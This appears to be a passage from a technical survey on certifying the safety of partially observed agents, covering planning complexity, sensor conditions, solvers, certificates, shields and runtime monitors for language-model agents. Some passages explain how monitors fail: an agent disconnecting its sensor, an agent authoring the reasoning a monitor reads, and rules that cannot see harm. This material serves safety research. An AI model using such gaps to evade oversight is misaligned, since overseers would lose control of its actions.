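Golowich and colleagues turned this into a lower bound using the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0. If ETH is true, no planner for γ-observable models can run in time K^(o(log K)/γ), where o(log K) is any function that grows more slowly than log K. The planning algorithm is then nearly optimal for fixed γ.

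### What remains after the refutation of ETH

In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted ETH with an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), up to a polynomial factor. The lower bound for planning relied on ETH, so it lost its support. But as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false.

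In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) proposed returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. SH is the hypothesis that no algorithm solves satisfiability in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) on inputs of length L, for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithm is not fast enough to refute SH. Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to the corresponding statement about 3-SAT, with the number of variables n in place of L.

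Brunner and colleagues do not list POMDP planning among their examples, but a slightly weaker lower bound follows from their hypothesis and the series of trials. The derivation takes γ as fixed and uses logarithms to base 2:

1. A 3-SAT formula with n variables becomes a planning problem of size K, where log K is at most a constant times √n for large n. Writing the problem down takes time 2^(O(√n)).
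2. Suppose a planner ran in time K^((log K)^(1−ε)). This equals 2^((log K)^(2−ε)).
3. Substituting √n for log K gives a 3-SAT algorithm with a running time of about 2^(n^(1−ε/2)), which SH forbids.

This agrees with a general theorem by Brunner and colleagues. It applies to translations from 3-SAT that take time 2^(O(s^α)), for some α below 1, and produce a problem with parameter N of about s^b, where s is the number of variables plus clauses. Under SH, that problem has no algorithm with running time 2^(O(N^(1/b−ε))) times a polynomial in the input length. Setting N = log K and α = b = 1/2 rules out 2^(O((log K)^(2−ε))), as in the derivation.

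The difference from the old bound is small. For example, ETH would have ruled out a planner with running time K^(log K / log log K), but SH does not. The bound also applies to decodable models, because a decoder for the sensor in the trials can guess the state the sensor shows, and this guess is right with probability at least γ.

A much weaker assumption than SH is enough to rule out a polynomial-time planner, because such a planner would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(√n)), far faster than the new algorithm. P ≠ NP would not be enough, since it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT.

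The refutation does not give a faster planner either. The proof translates formulas into planning problems, so a better algorithm for formulas does not give a better one for planning problems in general. Fortnow points out that the algorithm gives no improvement even for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

The new algorithm also has no practical effect on 3-SAT itself. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best running time just tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in a computer's memory.

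### Sensors that sometimes announce the state

Quasipolynomial planning applies only to runs with a time limit. For unlimited runs, no algorithm can in general answer the limit-sure question or estimate the best chance of reaching a goal, but a different condition on the sensors makes both possible.

A POMDP is revealing if, every time the agent enters a state, there is a positive chance, however small, that a signal identifies that state with certainty. The backup light doesn't meet this condition because both colours can appear whether or not there is a backup. Suppose engineers add a blue signal that appears in 1% of readings when there is a backup, and a yellow one that appears in 1% of readings when there isn't. An agent that waits for blue or yellow then never loses data and finishes with probability 1, after 100 readings on average. With the original light, it could make the risk of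 losing data as small as desired, but not zero.

If a signal reveals each state with probability at least p, the sensor is also γ-observable with γ ≥ p. The backup light shows that the converse is false.

Belly and colleagues studied two versions of this idea:

- In a strongly revealing model, every possible change of state can come with a signal that identifies the new state. An algorithm can check this in polynomial time.
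- In a weakly revealing model, the agent can work out the exact state infinitely often with probability 1, whatever policy it follows. A system that keeps restarting with a visible signal is one example. Checking this condition is EXPTIME-complete.

Belly and colleagues proved that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide whether some policy for a strongly revealing model meets a parity objective with probability 1. For weakly revealing models, the problem is also EXPTIME-complete for Büchi and coBüchi objectives, but it is undecidable for some parity objectives. An agent may also have to wait a very long time for an observation that reveals the current state. The same paper describes a weakly revealing model with n + 2 states in which no such observation can occur for the first 2^n − 2 steps.

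The algorithm for strongly revealing models tracks only belief supports. This works because the agent's uncertainty can't build up forever. Whenever a signal identifies the state, the support contains only that state and the probabilities no longer matter. Belly and colleagues compared their algorithm with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods in simulations of a strongly revealing version of the tiger problem. Even with moderate tuning, none of the three matched its performance.

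Asadi and colleagues extended these results to numerical questions. In strongly revealing models, some policy always attains the best possible probability, so limit-sure and almost-sure success coincide. An exponential-time algorithm can also approximate this probability to any chosen precision. For a goal that the agent must reach and recognise, the proof has three parts:

1. An action is reliable if it preserves the best chance of success. If the agent picks reliable actions at random, then within a known number of steps there is at least a fixed chance that a signal shows it has reached the goal or can no longer do so.
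2. Almost all runs therefore end within a time limit that the algorithm can calculate, and ignoring later steps changes the answer very little.
3. Within that limit, the algorithm can approximate the best probability using a finite set of beliefs.

Both results can help with models that are not revealing. Belly and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of announcing the state to any model. If no policy succeeds with probability 1 even with this help, none does in the original, but a "yes" for the altered model does not imply a "yes" for the original. For example, suppose the backup agent may read the light only once. An agent that saw the whole state would always succeed, but with a 1% chance of an announcement, no policy can guarantee success, so the test correctly gives "no" for the original model. The best success probability in the altered model is also an upper bound for the original.

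Revealing signals do not make every problem with hidden information decidable. Belly and colleagues proved that two-player games with coBüchi objectives remain undecidable even if they are strongly revealing.

### When harm leaves no trace

Checking that harm never occurs requires the model's state to record whether it has already occurred. If the sensors don't show this record, the conditions above can fail. The backup example has this problem. The light has γ = 0.8 if the only states are "present" and "absent", but the full model also contains "done" and "lost", and the agent sees nothing in either. Two agents that disagree only about whether the state is "done" or "lost" expect the same observations, so γ = 0. The model isn't revealing either, because no observation ever shows that the file is lost.

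A hidden record weakens decodability less, because a decoder can guess the record at random. A record with two possible values at most halves ρ, which falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the full backup model. Dobson and colleagues' theorem therefore still applies to runs with a time limit. In their setting, rewards depend on observations, so the model needs a final audit that shows whether any harm occurred. The audit comes after the agent's last action, so it can't help the agent.

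If the requirement is that no harm ever occur, a simpler remedy is to add an imaginary alarm to the model that sounds as soon as harm occurs. This doesn't change the best achievable probability of safety, because an agent without the alarm can act as if it has not sounded. In runs without harm, that agent does exactly what an agent with the alarm would do. In runs with harm, it has already failed, so its later actions make no difference. If the agent only has to reach a goal once, the certifier can announce success in the same way. Belly and colleagues announce both death and victory in their tiger problem to make the model revealing, and note that this does not make the goal easier to achieve.

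| Condition | The light alone | Full backup model | Full model with losses and successes announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-observable | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.8 |
| ρ-decodable | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
| Revealing | No | No | No |

The alarm works only when a single harmful event decides the outcome. Suppose an agent looks after 100 files and may lose at most one. Announcing losses would give the agent useful information, because if it knew it had lost a file, it would be more careful with the rest. The model with the alarm then gives only an upper bound on how well the real agent can do. The record has three relevant values (no losses, one loss, or more than one), and leaving it hidden can divide ρ by three.

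The conditions must also hold in every state the agent can bring about. If the backup agent can disconnect the light, the model must include states where the light is off and gives no information about the backup. This reduces γ to 0 and ρ to 0.5. With 1,000 possible hidden states instead of two, disconnecting the sensor would reduce ρ to at most 0.001. A similar problem arises when a monitor uses an AI agent's written reasoning as an observation, because the agent produces the text.

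## Benchmarks of approximate solvers and checkable certificates

The quasipolynomial algorithms for informative sensors have a bounded running time, but they are too slow to use. Solvers used in practice may run for a very long time or never finish, but every lower and upper bound they return on the unknown probability is proven. They stop once the gap between the two bounds is small enough to show whether the agent can meet its requirement.

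### Bounds from an agent that sees everything

Imagine an agent that sees the whole state. It can do anything a real agent can do, and more, so its highest possible risk is an upper bound on the risk of every real agent, however badly that agent behaves. Computing this bound is a problem about an ordinary MDP. Let x(s) be the highest probability of ever reaching Bad from state s. It is 1 in bad states, and in all other states

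x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

A linear program finds the smallest nonnegative solution in polynomial time.

For the backup agent alone, the bound is 1, because an agent that knows whether there is a backup and wants to lose data can always do so. The bound becomes useful once the model includes a shield, such as one that waits until one colour leads by three and from then on permits only the matching action. The model then has 16 states: seven possible leads with a backup, seven without one, "done" and "lost". Even an agent that knows whether there is a backup can now do no better at losing data than to keep reading until one colour leads by three. The wrong colour gets there first with probability 1/730, so no agent behind this shield can lose data with a higher probability than that.

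The same calculation can identify a bad shield. Suppose the shield never settles on one action but keeps updating a counter that stays between −3 and 3, ignoring any reading that would move the counter outside that range. A saboteur can then keep taking readings until the counter reaches the wrong end, which eventually happens with probability 1.

An all-seeing agent also gives an upper bound on the best achievable safety, while any concrete policy gives a lower bound. With unlimited readings, the controller that waits for a lead of two succeeds with probability 0.988, so the backup agent's best chance of success is between 0.988 and 1. These bounds don't show whether a requirement of 0.99 can be met. Waiting for a lead of three raises the lower bound to 0.9986, which shows that it can.

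The upper bound can be close to the true value when hidden information matters little. Volk and colleagues analysed a version of First Orchard in which the players see which kinds of fruit are left but not how many pieces. They used Storm, an open-source probabilistic model checker, to compute the players' best chance of winning. It is 0.63135, the same as with full observation, because players can keep count. If someone secretly takes some fruit before the game, the best chance is 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 for players who see everything.

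### Better upper bounds from hints

If the backup agent is allowed only three readings, its best chance of success is 0.972, but the all-seeing agent still succeeds with probability 1. The simple upper bound therefore can't show that a requirement of 0.99 is impossible to meet.

A solver can lower the bound by giving the imaginary agent less help. It chooses a short list of beliefs, and after each reading a hint moves the agent's belief to one on the list. For example, if the agent's belief that there is a backup is 0.9, the hint moves it to 1 with 80% probability and to 0.5 with 20% probability, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. An agent with the hint can do no worse than one without it. The solver then has to compute values only for the beliefs on the list.

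| Beliefs on the list | Upper bound for three readings |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (the hint reveals the state) | 1 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.996 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1 | 0.972 |

With five beliefs, the bound is exact and rules out 0.99. Norman, Parker and Zou (2015), in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems*, built a method based on such grids into PRISM, another model checker. The method also constructs a policy to get a lower bound, and the user can refine the grid if the gap between the bounds is too wide. They applied it to a security protocol, a scheduling problem and a device that limits information leaks, often with precise results.

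### Exploring beliefs and cutting off the rest

Lower bounds come from exploring the beliefs that can actually arise. There may be infinitely many, so the solver stops at some of them, the cut-offs, and gives each a value that some policy is known to achieve. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, compute this value in two steps:

1. Fix any policy and calculate its chance of success U(s) from each hidden state s. This takes one system of linear equations.
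2. At a cut-off belief b, use the average Σₛ b(s) · U(s).

In the backup example, the policy "delete now" succeeds with probability 1 if there is a backup and 0 if there isn't. At a green lead of three, its average success probability is therefore 729/730. By symmetry, "overwrite now" has the same average at a red lead of three. Exploring only the seven beliefs with leads from −3 to 3 gives a lower bound of 729/730 for the whole problem, and exploring the nine with leads from −4 to 4 raises it to 6,561/6,562.

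Bork and colleagues implemented the method in Storm and compared its results with upper bounds from an earlier method.

| Model | States | Bounds on the best value | Time for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover with limited fuel | 208 | 0.67 to 0.69 | under 1 second |
| Larger rover model | 470 | 0.45 to 0.51 | under 1 second |
| Drone | 1,226 | 0.79 to 0.94 | under 1 second |
| Network (expected reward) | about 200,000 | 769 to 819 | 290 seconds |

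PRISM took 4,625 seconds on the smallest of these models and either timed out or ran out of memory on the other three. Even so, a gap between the bounds can leave the certifier without an answer. For example, if the drone has to succeed with probability 0.9, these bounds don't show whether any policy is good enough.

Bork and colleagues also tried replacing an unexplored belief with a similar one and subtracting a penalty for the difference. On the network model, this took 6,640 seconds and gave the same lower bound of 769.

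Upper bounds on risk can use cut-offs too. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) first assumes that every unexplored belief leads straight to a bad state, then replaces this with the less pessimistic value for an agent that can observe the full state. It notes that exploration can get stuck among beliefs far from the goal, or follow a long series of beliefs that hardly differ. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) tries to avoid this by using the current upper and lower bounds to choose which beliefs to explore next. Its method outperformed earlier belief-based methods in the paper's experiments.

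Cut-offs work worst when the agent has to stay safe forever. Once a run reaches its goal, later cut-offs can't affect it, but a run that only has to stay safe never ends. If new beliefs keep arising, every safe run eventually reaches a cut-off, and if the solver has no safe policy from there, it has to count the run as a failure.

Chakraborty and colleagues found this on grids where a robot must avoid holes. The robot can't tell safe cells apart, and each move has a 10% chance of leaving it where it was. On 5 × 5 grids, Storm explored about 18 million beliefs and still returned a lower bound of 0, although another program found very simple safe policies in milliseconds.

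One remedy is to use such policies at the cut-offs, as *Search and Explore* (2023) does with finite-state controllers. For each memory node, it averages the controller's chances of success over the belief, then uses the highest average. The controllers have to be small because the solver must first compute these chances for every combination of state and node.

### Searching for a small controller

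Finding a good controller of a given size is NP-complete if the controller makes no random choices. Bork and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is complete for ETR, the existential theory of the reals, if the controller may choose at random. ETR lies between NP and PSPACE and contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

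The polynomials come from the unknown probabilities. Suppose a backup agent reacts only to the latest colour. It deletes with probability p after green, overwrites with probability q after red, and otherwise reads again. Its probability of losing data is

½ · [ q / (9p + q) + p / (p + 9q) ]

The minimum is 0.1, at p = q, so no policy without memory, even a randomized one, can succeed with probability above 0.9. Adding memory nodes adds unknowns and raises the degrees of the polynomials.

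Even without randomness, the number of candidate controllers grows very quickly with the number of nodes. A controller for the backup agent with n nodes has 3^n ways to assign actions and n^(2n) ways to assign next nodes, which gives about 2.4 billion controllers with five nodes and 1.6 trillion with six. Six nodes are enough to meet the requirement of 0.99. A six-node controller that deletes when green leads by three and overwrites when red leads by two succeeds with probability 0.993.

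PAYNT, the program that solved the grids so quickly, searches through controllers of increasing size. Chakraborty and colleagues built an alternative called CPLUS, which learns a controller from examples:

1. A planner that simulates possible futures suggests actions for some short histories.
2. CPLUS merges histories that led to the same advice in every continuation it has tried. Each group becomes a memory node.
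3. Storm computes the exact risk of the resulting controller. If this is low enough, CPLUS stops.
4. Otherwise Storm lists runs that end in harm. CPLUS looks for a point in them where the controller departed from the planner's advice, adds it to the examples and repeats the process.

CPLUS is certain to finish only if the planner's own policy needs finite memory and beats the threshold by some margin.

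Chakraborty and colleagues compared the three programs with a time limit of 600 seconds. In the hallway problem, a robot must move right 50 times and then down. In the card game, one card in a deck appears twice, and the player must identify the duplicate from random draws. The grid results cover five random grids of each size.

| Problem | Required probability | Storm's lower bound | PAYNT | CPLUS |
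|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grids | 0.5 | 0 after 227 seconds | Solved all 5 in 0.004 seconds each | Solved all 5 in 4.8 seconds each |
| 20 × 20 grids | 0.5 | 0 after 337 seconds | Solved 4 of 5 in 0.01 seconds each | Solved none |
| Hallway, 154 states | 0.99 | 1 after 1 second | Not solved | Solved in 139 seconds |
| Card game, 356 states | 0.5 | 0.51 after 93 seconds | Not solved | Not solved |

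Each program fails on a problem that another solves easily. PAYNT does well when a one-node controller is enough, but it can't build one as large as the 53-node controller that CPLUS found for the hallway problem. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running several methods side by side, which is sensible because a certifier needs only one of them to succeed.

### Searching for safe sets of states

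If harm must have probability 0 and success probability 1, a solver needs to track only belief supports, the sets of states the agent might be in. The deletion procedure starts with all of these sets and removes the unsafe ones. In *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) instead build up a collection of safe sets without listing them individually.

They use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The formula describes a policy with very little memory. Its variables record which actions the policy takes after each observation and which states it can then pass through. Further variables rank the states to make sure that the policy makes progress towards the goal. The search goes as follows:

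1. Begin with the goal states as the known safe region.
2. Ask the solver for a simple policy that reaches this region from some new set of states without risking harm.
3. Add the new set to the region. Later policies may use it as a shortcut by switching to the policy already found for it.
4. Repeat until the solver finds nothing new.

The search can produce a complicated policy by joining simple ones. Every set it adds is safe, but it may miss some safe sets, so a safe policy might still exist even if the search doesn't reach the starting set.

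Junges and colleagues tested the search on 12 problems, using one laptop core and a 15-minute limit, and it found a safe policy for all of them. A problem with 816 states and 7.7 × 10^25 belief supports took 226 seconds. The largest, with 13,021 states, took 40 seconds. A standard model checker working directly on the belief supports solved only three of the 12 problems, even though it stored the supports in compressed form.

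Some common problems also have a structure that makes them easier in theory. In the backup example, the hidden fact never changes while the agent is gathering evidence. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) studies models of this kind, in which the agent is in one of several known environments but doesn't know which. Once the agent rules out an environment, it never has to consider it again. The paper proves that deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 in every environment is PSPACE-complete, compared with EXPTIME-complete for POMDPs in general. With two environments, as in the backup example, the problem takes polynomial time. But an agent with 60 files faces 2^60 environments, so the result helps only if the list of environments is short.

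### Certificates that are easier to check than to find

A certifier doesn't have to trust any of these solvers if they provide a certificate, a mathematical object that proves safety and takes less computation to check than to find. A finite-state controller is one example, since a checker can compute its exact risk by solving linear equations. A list of safe sets is another, since a checker can confirm in one pass of the deletion procedure that nothing has to be removed.

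Neither kind of check works directly for a policy that depends on infinitely many beliefs. A barrier certificate replaces the list with a function B that assigns a number to every belief and meets three conditions:

- B(b₀) ≤ 0 for the starting belief b₀.
- B(b) > 0 for every unacceptable belief b.
- If B(b) ≤ 0, then B(b′) ≤ 0 for every belief b′ that can come next under the policy.

An acceptable belief can then never become unacceptable. Suppose the backup agent deletes only if it is at least 99% sure that there is a backup, and overwrites only if it is at least 99% sure that there isn't. Let B(b) = b(lost) − 0.01, so a belief is unacceptable if it gives "lost" a probability above 1%.

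b(lost) starts at 0. A reading doesn't change it, and an action raises it to at most 0.01 and ends the run, so all three conditions hold. The overall probability of a loss is the average of b(lost) over all histories, so it is at most 1%.

This short proof covers infinitely many beliefs and works for any error rate, but it assumes the agent's beliefs are correct. If the light is wrong more often than the agent assumes, the real risk can exceed 1%.

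For larger systems, the hard part is finding B. Programs usually search among simple functions, such as low-degree polynomials. If the search fails, the system may still be safe.

### A robot with two doors and a biased beacon

*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) presents Verena, a program that finds both a policy and a certificate when states and actions are real numbers. The paper illustrates it with a robot that must fly through a wall.

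The robot starts at an unknown altitude y between 0 and 6. It moves one unit to the right at each step and can change its altitude by any amount u from −1 to 1. The wall is at horizontal position 7 and has two doors, one at altitudes between 0 and 1 and the other between 2 and 3. At position 1, a beacon gives a single reading of the robot's altitude. The reading is either 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot cannot tell which.

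The robot needs to remember only one number, w. It sets w to the beacon's reading and adds u after each later move. The hidden altitude is then always one of two values:

y = w − 1 (if the beacon read too high) or y = w + 1 (if it read too low)

The robot never learns which is true. It steers w towards 1.5, and it has enough moves to get there from any possible reading. At w = 1.5, its altitude is either 0.5 or 2.5, and there is a door at both.

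The coarser statement "y is between w − 1 and w + 1" is also true of the same safe policy, but it isn't precise enough to prove that the policy is safe. At w = 1.5, it allows every altitude from 0.5 to 2.5, including the stretch of wall between the doors.

Pan and colleagues call their proofs epistemic certificates. Each has two parts: a relation that gives the hidden states compatible with each memory value, and a set of winning memory values. The checker has to confirm three things:

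1. The initial memory value is winning and covers every possible starting state.
2. Every hidden state compatible with a winning memory value is safe.
3. After any step from a winning memory value, the updated value is winning too and covers the new hidden state.

For the robot, w is winning at position x, from the beacon up to the wall, if x − 6 < w < 9 − x. At position 6, for example, w must be between 0 and 3, because it has to end between 1 and 2 and the last move can change it by at most 1. A solver can check these conditions on real numbers without listing any states.

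To find certificates, Verena first computes which hidden states are possible after short histories. Many of the formulas differ only in their constants. For example, the possible altitudes are 0.5 and 2.5 after one beacon reading, and 1.5 and 3.5 after another. Verena replaces the constants with a variable, w, and then solves a game with full information in which the positions are memory values. If it finds no winning strategy, it repeats the process with longer histories. The search may never end, which is unavoidable because the problem is undecidable in general, even with full observation.

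Pan and colleagues tested Verena on 30 problems with infinitely many states and actions, with a limit of 300 seconds each. The problems involved drones, robots, a Mars lander and network traffic control. Verena solved 29, with a median time of 15.6 seconds and a maximum of 218.4 seconds. Ten of the 30 problems have no safe strategy, so solving them meant proving that none exists.

Verena's success depended on choosing the right thing to remember. It solved 44 of 45 problems, counting these 30 and 15 others with finitely many actions. It solved only 22 when Pan and colleagues made it remember just the latest observation, and 27 when it remembered the last two or three. A short window fails in the robot problem, for example, because the one useful reading comes six steps before the wall.

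Verena's models have no probabilities, so with the usual status light Verena, like the deletion procedure, could certify only a backup agent that keeps reading the light forever. If the light were wrong at most once per run, a lead of two readings for one state would prove that state true, and the agent could finish safely within four readings.

### From benchmarks to real systems

The number of states poorly predicts difficulty in these benchmarks. The satisfiability search handled 13,021 states in under a minute, while PAYNT and CPLUS both failed on a card game with 356 states. This is consistent with the hardness proofs, which show that every general algorithm is slow on some inputs. The benchmarks show that many problems people write in practice avoid this slowness.

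It is hard to tell from benchmarks how many problems a solver can handle, because researchers choose the problems. Pan and colleagues assembled their own collection because no standard one existed for their setting. Verena's success on 29 of 30 problems is good evidence that it works on problems of those kinds, but it doesn't give the probability that Verena will work on a new one.

The problems are also small. The largest model in these comparisons that lists its states explicitly has about 200,000 states, far fewer than a model of the agent with 60 files would need. Verena avoids listing states, but its policies need to store only a few numbers, with a median of two. No benchmark here includes a large neural network or a realistic computer system.

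Finally, people wrote all of these models by hand, and the solvers take them as correct. Checking a certificate can catch a mistake by the solver but not a mistake in the model. If the beacon were off by 1.6 instead of 1, the robot's certificate would still pass every check. The robot would steer w to 1.5 as planned, arrive at an altitude of −0.1 or 3.1, and hit the wall.

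## Experiments with shields and reports from AI agents in use

The solvers in these benchmarks start from a complete model, build a policy and prove it safe. Many agents instead learn by trial and error, and can do harm long before there is a finished policy to check. A shield can protect such an agent from its first action onward, because the safety proof concerns the shield, not what the agent has learned.

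### How a shield works around a learning agent

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, placed a shield between a learning agent and its environment. Each step goes as follows:

1. A state estimator updates the belief support, the set of states that are still possible, using the latest action and observation.
2. The shield finds the actions it can permit. An action is permitted only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still reach the goal with probability 1 and no risk of harm.
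3. The agent chooses among the permitted actions by whatever rule it has learned so far, receives a reward and adjusts its rule.

Suppose the backup agent has the improved status light, which shows blue in 1% of readings if there is a backup and yellow in 1% of readings if there isn't. At the start, the shield permits only reading the light. It also permits deleting after a blue signal and overwriting after a yellow one. Even an untrained agent that picks permitted actions at random never loses data, and it finishes after 101 readings on average.

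Carr and colleagues prove two separate results, because an agent can avoid harm without ever reaching its goal. Every shielded agent avoids harm, and every shielded agent that keeps trying all the permitted actions also reaches the goal with probability 1. They give no limit on how long this takes.

The shield also blocks dead ends. If the agent could permanently disconnect the light before seeing blue or yellow, doing so would lose no data but would leave the agent no way to finish without risk. A shield that only prevented harm would allow the disconnection.

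With the original light, this kind of shield is useless, because it can never permit a deletion or an overwrite.

### Experiments in six small worlds

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six grid worlds. In Obstacle, an agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it starts or how far each move takes it. In Evade, an agent must reach a door before a faster robot catches it, and it can see only nearby squares unless it uses a turn to scan the whole grid. Computing each shield took at most a few minutes, with 6 seconds for a world with 270 states and 19 seconds for one with 331.

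The experiments trained agents with five standard deep reinforcement learning methods. The table gives the results for one of these, REINFORCE, which adjusts a neural network after each episode according to the rewards earned in that episode. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and the counts are averages over the six worlds.

| Use of the shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
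|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An episode can contain at most one violation, so the unshielded agents did harm in 63% of their training episodes. They still did harm after training, even though the rewards penalised it. Giving an agent the belief support without the shield did not make it safe either, because the belief support shows which states are possible but not what the agent's actions will lead to, which an untrained agent has not yet learned.

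The two zeros follow from the theorem, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements it correctly. No theorem covers the other rows. Phasing out the shield worked well on average in these six worlds, but an agent trained this way could still fail often in another. Its low count during training is also partly due to the shield, which was still blocking some unsafe actions.

The shield also often made agents more useful. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield. With the shield, it couldn't crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. A learning agent with the shield therefore earned the reward for finishing much more often and could learn from it.

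In Evade, the shield made little difference to the rewards. Most of the moves it blocked carried only a very small chance of a collision, so unshielded agents that made them were rarely caught. A shield based on belief supports has to treat a tiny risk like a large one. At one point the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent scanned the grid instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be.

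Rewards alone can also teach an agent to stay safe without doing its task. In a world called Avoid, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 1,000 for being caught, and gains 1,000 for reaching the far corner. Without help from a model, the agent learned to stay in its own corner, out of the patrols' reach, for all 100 steps. It scored −100, compared with 991 for the best policy.

Much of the difficulty came from the hidden information. When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in every world, even without a shield.

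### When the model behind the shield is wrong

The shield requires information about which changes of state are possible, but not about how likely they are. If the blue signal appears in 0.1% of readings instead of 1%, the agent waits ten times as long but still never loses data.

Leaving a possibility out of the model is more dangerous. Suppose the light also shows blue by mistake once in a million readings when there is no backup, and the model omits this error. In a run without a backup, yellow is 10,000 times as likely as blue at each reading, so blue comes first in about 1 run in 10,000. In those runs, the shield permits a deletion that loses data.

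The shield can detect such a mistake if an observation rules out every state that was still possible. The model must then be wrong, and the shield can stop the agent. The shield cannot detect a false blue signal this way, because the model allows for a blue signal at any time.

Carr and colleagues prove that a shield still prevents harm if its model includes possibilities that don't exist in the real world, as long as the model also includes every possibility that does. One sentence in their paper states this condition backwards, but the formal definition is correct. If the agent must also reach its goal, the model has to include exactly the right possibilities. For example, if the model includes a blue signal that the real light never shows, the agent may wait for it forever.

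Engineers can't solve this problem by adding every conceivable error to the model. Once the model allows both false blue and false yellow signals, no signal is conclusive, and the shield blocks deletions and overwrites forever. Engineers have to decide which events are too unlikely to include, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

### Larger worlds and several agents

A shield based on belief supports may have to handle exponentially many of them. If 20 positions in a warehouse look alike, there are 1,048,575 nonempty sets of positions where the robot might be. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) builds the shield from smaller ones, each of which limits the size of the belief support. If the robot always knows which of two rooms it is in, and each room has ten positions, there are only 2 × 1,023 = 2,046 sets to consider.

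A team of agents with separate observations needs a shield for each agent, and these shields have to be more cautious than a single shield for the whole team. In the example of the two servers that each hold a copy of the same file, either agent may delete its copy, but not both at once. A central shield could permit whichever deletion the agents chose, while separate shields that can't communicate have to forbid one of the agents in advance from deleting its copy.

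A shield's effect on performance depends on its design. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) compared several combinations of trained policies and local shields. One shield restricted movement so severely that trained agents did only slightly better than agents acting at random with the same shield. Agents did best with a different shield, whether they had trained with it or received it only after training.

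### Filters that accept a small risk

A filter can be less cautious if it uses the full belief, with its probabilities, instead of the belief support. Wan and colleagues describe earlier work on such belief-space filters, which found that better state estimates let a filter block fewer actions. The rule "no deletion until green leads by three" is a filter of this kind for the backup agent.

Such a filter needs to know how often the light is wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting error margins from test data, can remove that requirement. An engineer could apply it to the backup agent as follows:

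1. Take 99 test files whose true state is known, and read each file's light 50 times.
2. For each file, record the largest lead that the wrong colour ever reached.
3. Make the agent wait for a lead one greater than the largest of these 99 numbers, and stop it if it doesn't get there within 50 readings.

If the next file comes from the same source as the test files, it is no more likely than any of the other 99 to have the largest wrong lead. So the chance that its wrong lead is larger than all of theirs is at most 1 in 100, whatever the light's error rate.

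With the usual light, the method sets the required lead at three in about 58% of calibrations and at two in about 29%. The 1% risk is an average over calibrations, and an agent that waits for a lead of two has a risk of 1.2%. If the light is stuck, so that every reading repeats the first, at least one test file will almost certainly show the wrong colour 50 times in a row. The required lead is then 51, so the agent never acts. A filter that relied on Bayes' rule and a 10% error rate would have treated the stuck light's readings as reliable.

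The guarantee covers the next file from the same source, but not a file the agent chooses after looking at many lights. Wan and colleagues make the same distinction between conformal certificates for belief-space filters, which hold for the runs one particular agent produces, and their own guarantee, which also covers agents that keep proposing actions until one is allowed.

### Rules for language-model agents

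Nobody has a complete list of states for an office computer or a customer-service system, so engineers usually control language-model agents with rules about individual actions. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a language for writing such rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For the backup agent, the trigger could be a request to delete a file, the condition would be that green leads by less than three, and the response would be to ask the user for confirmation.

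According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), software that blocks, logs or redirects actions in this way evaluates a rule in milliseconds.

Some rules concern the order of events, such as "check the customer's identity before showing the account". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, a system that translates such rules into logical formulas and restricts what the model can generate, so that the agent never issues a call that breaks them. In tests on several benchmarks with models of different sizes, agents using Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of cases and did no harm. They completed at least as many tasks as agents under existing safeguards, with modest extra computation.

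Perfect conformance means only that the agent followed the rules, which can refer only to what the monitor sees. Suppose the rule is "never delete unless the last reading was green, and never overwrite unless it was red". An agent that acts on its first reading follows this rule in every run but still loses data in 10% of them, and the monitor can't see the loss. The zero-harm figure is stronger evidence, but it applies only to the benchmark tasks.

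The rules themselves may also be wrong. Agent-C can use a language model to translate a written policy into formal rules, and it will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. *AgentSpec* also allows automatically generated rules, but has users review and approve them.

According to the survey, runtime monitors such as AgentSpec, Agent-C and ProbGuard best combine practicality with demonstrated safety improvements. But their guarantees cover only one or a few steps. For example, a rule against data loss would let the backup agent disconnect its light, a dead end that a shield with a full model would block.

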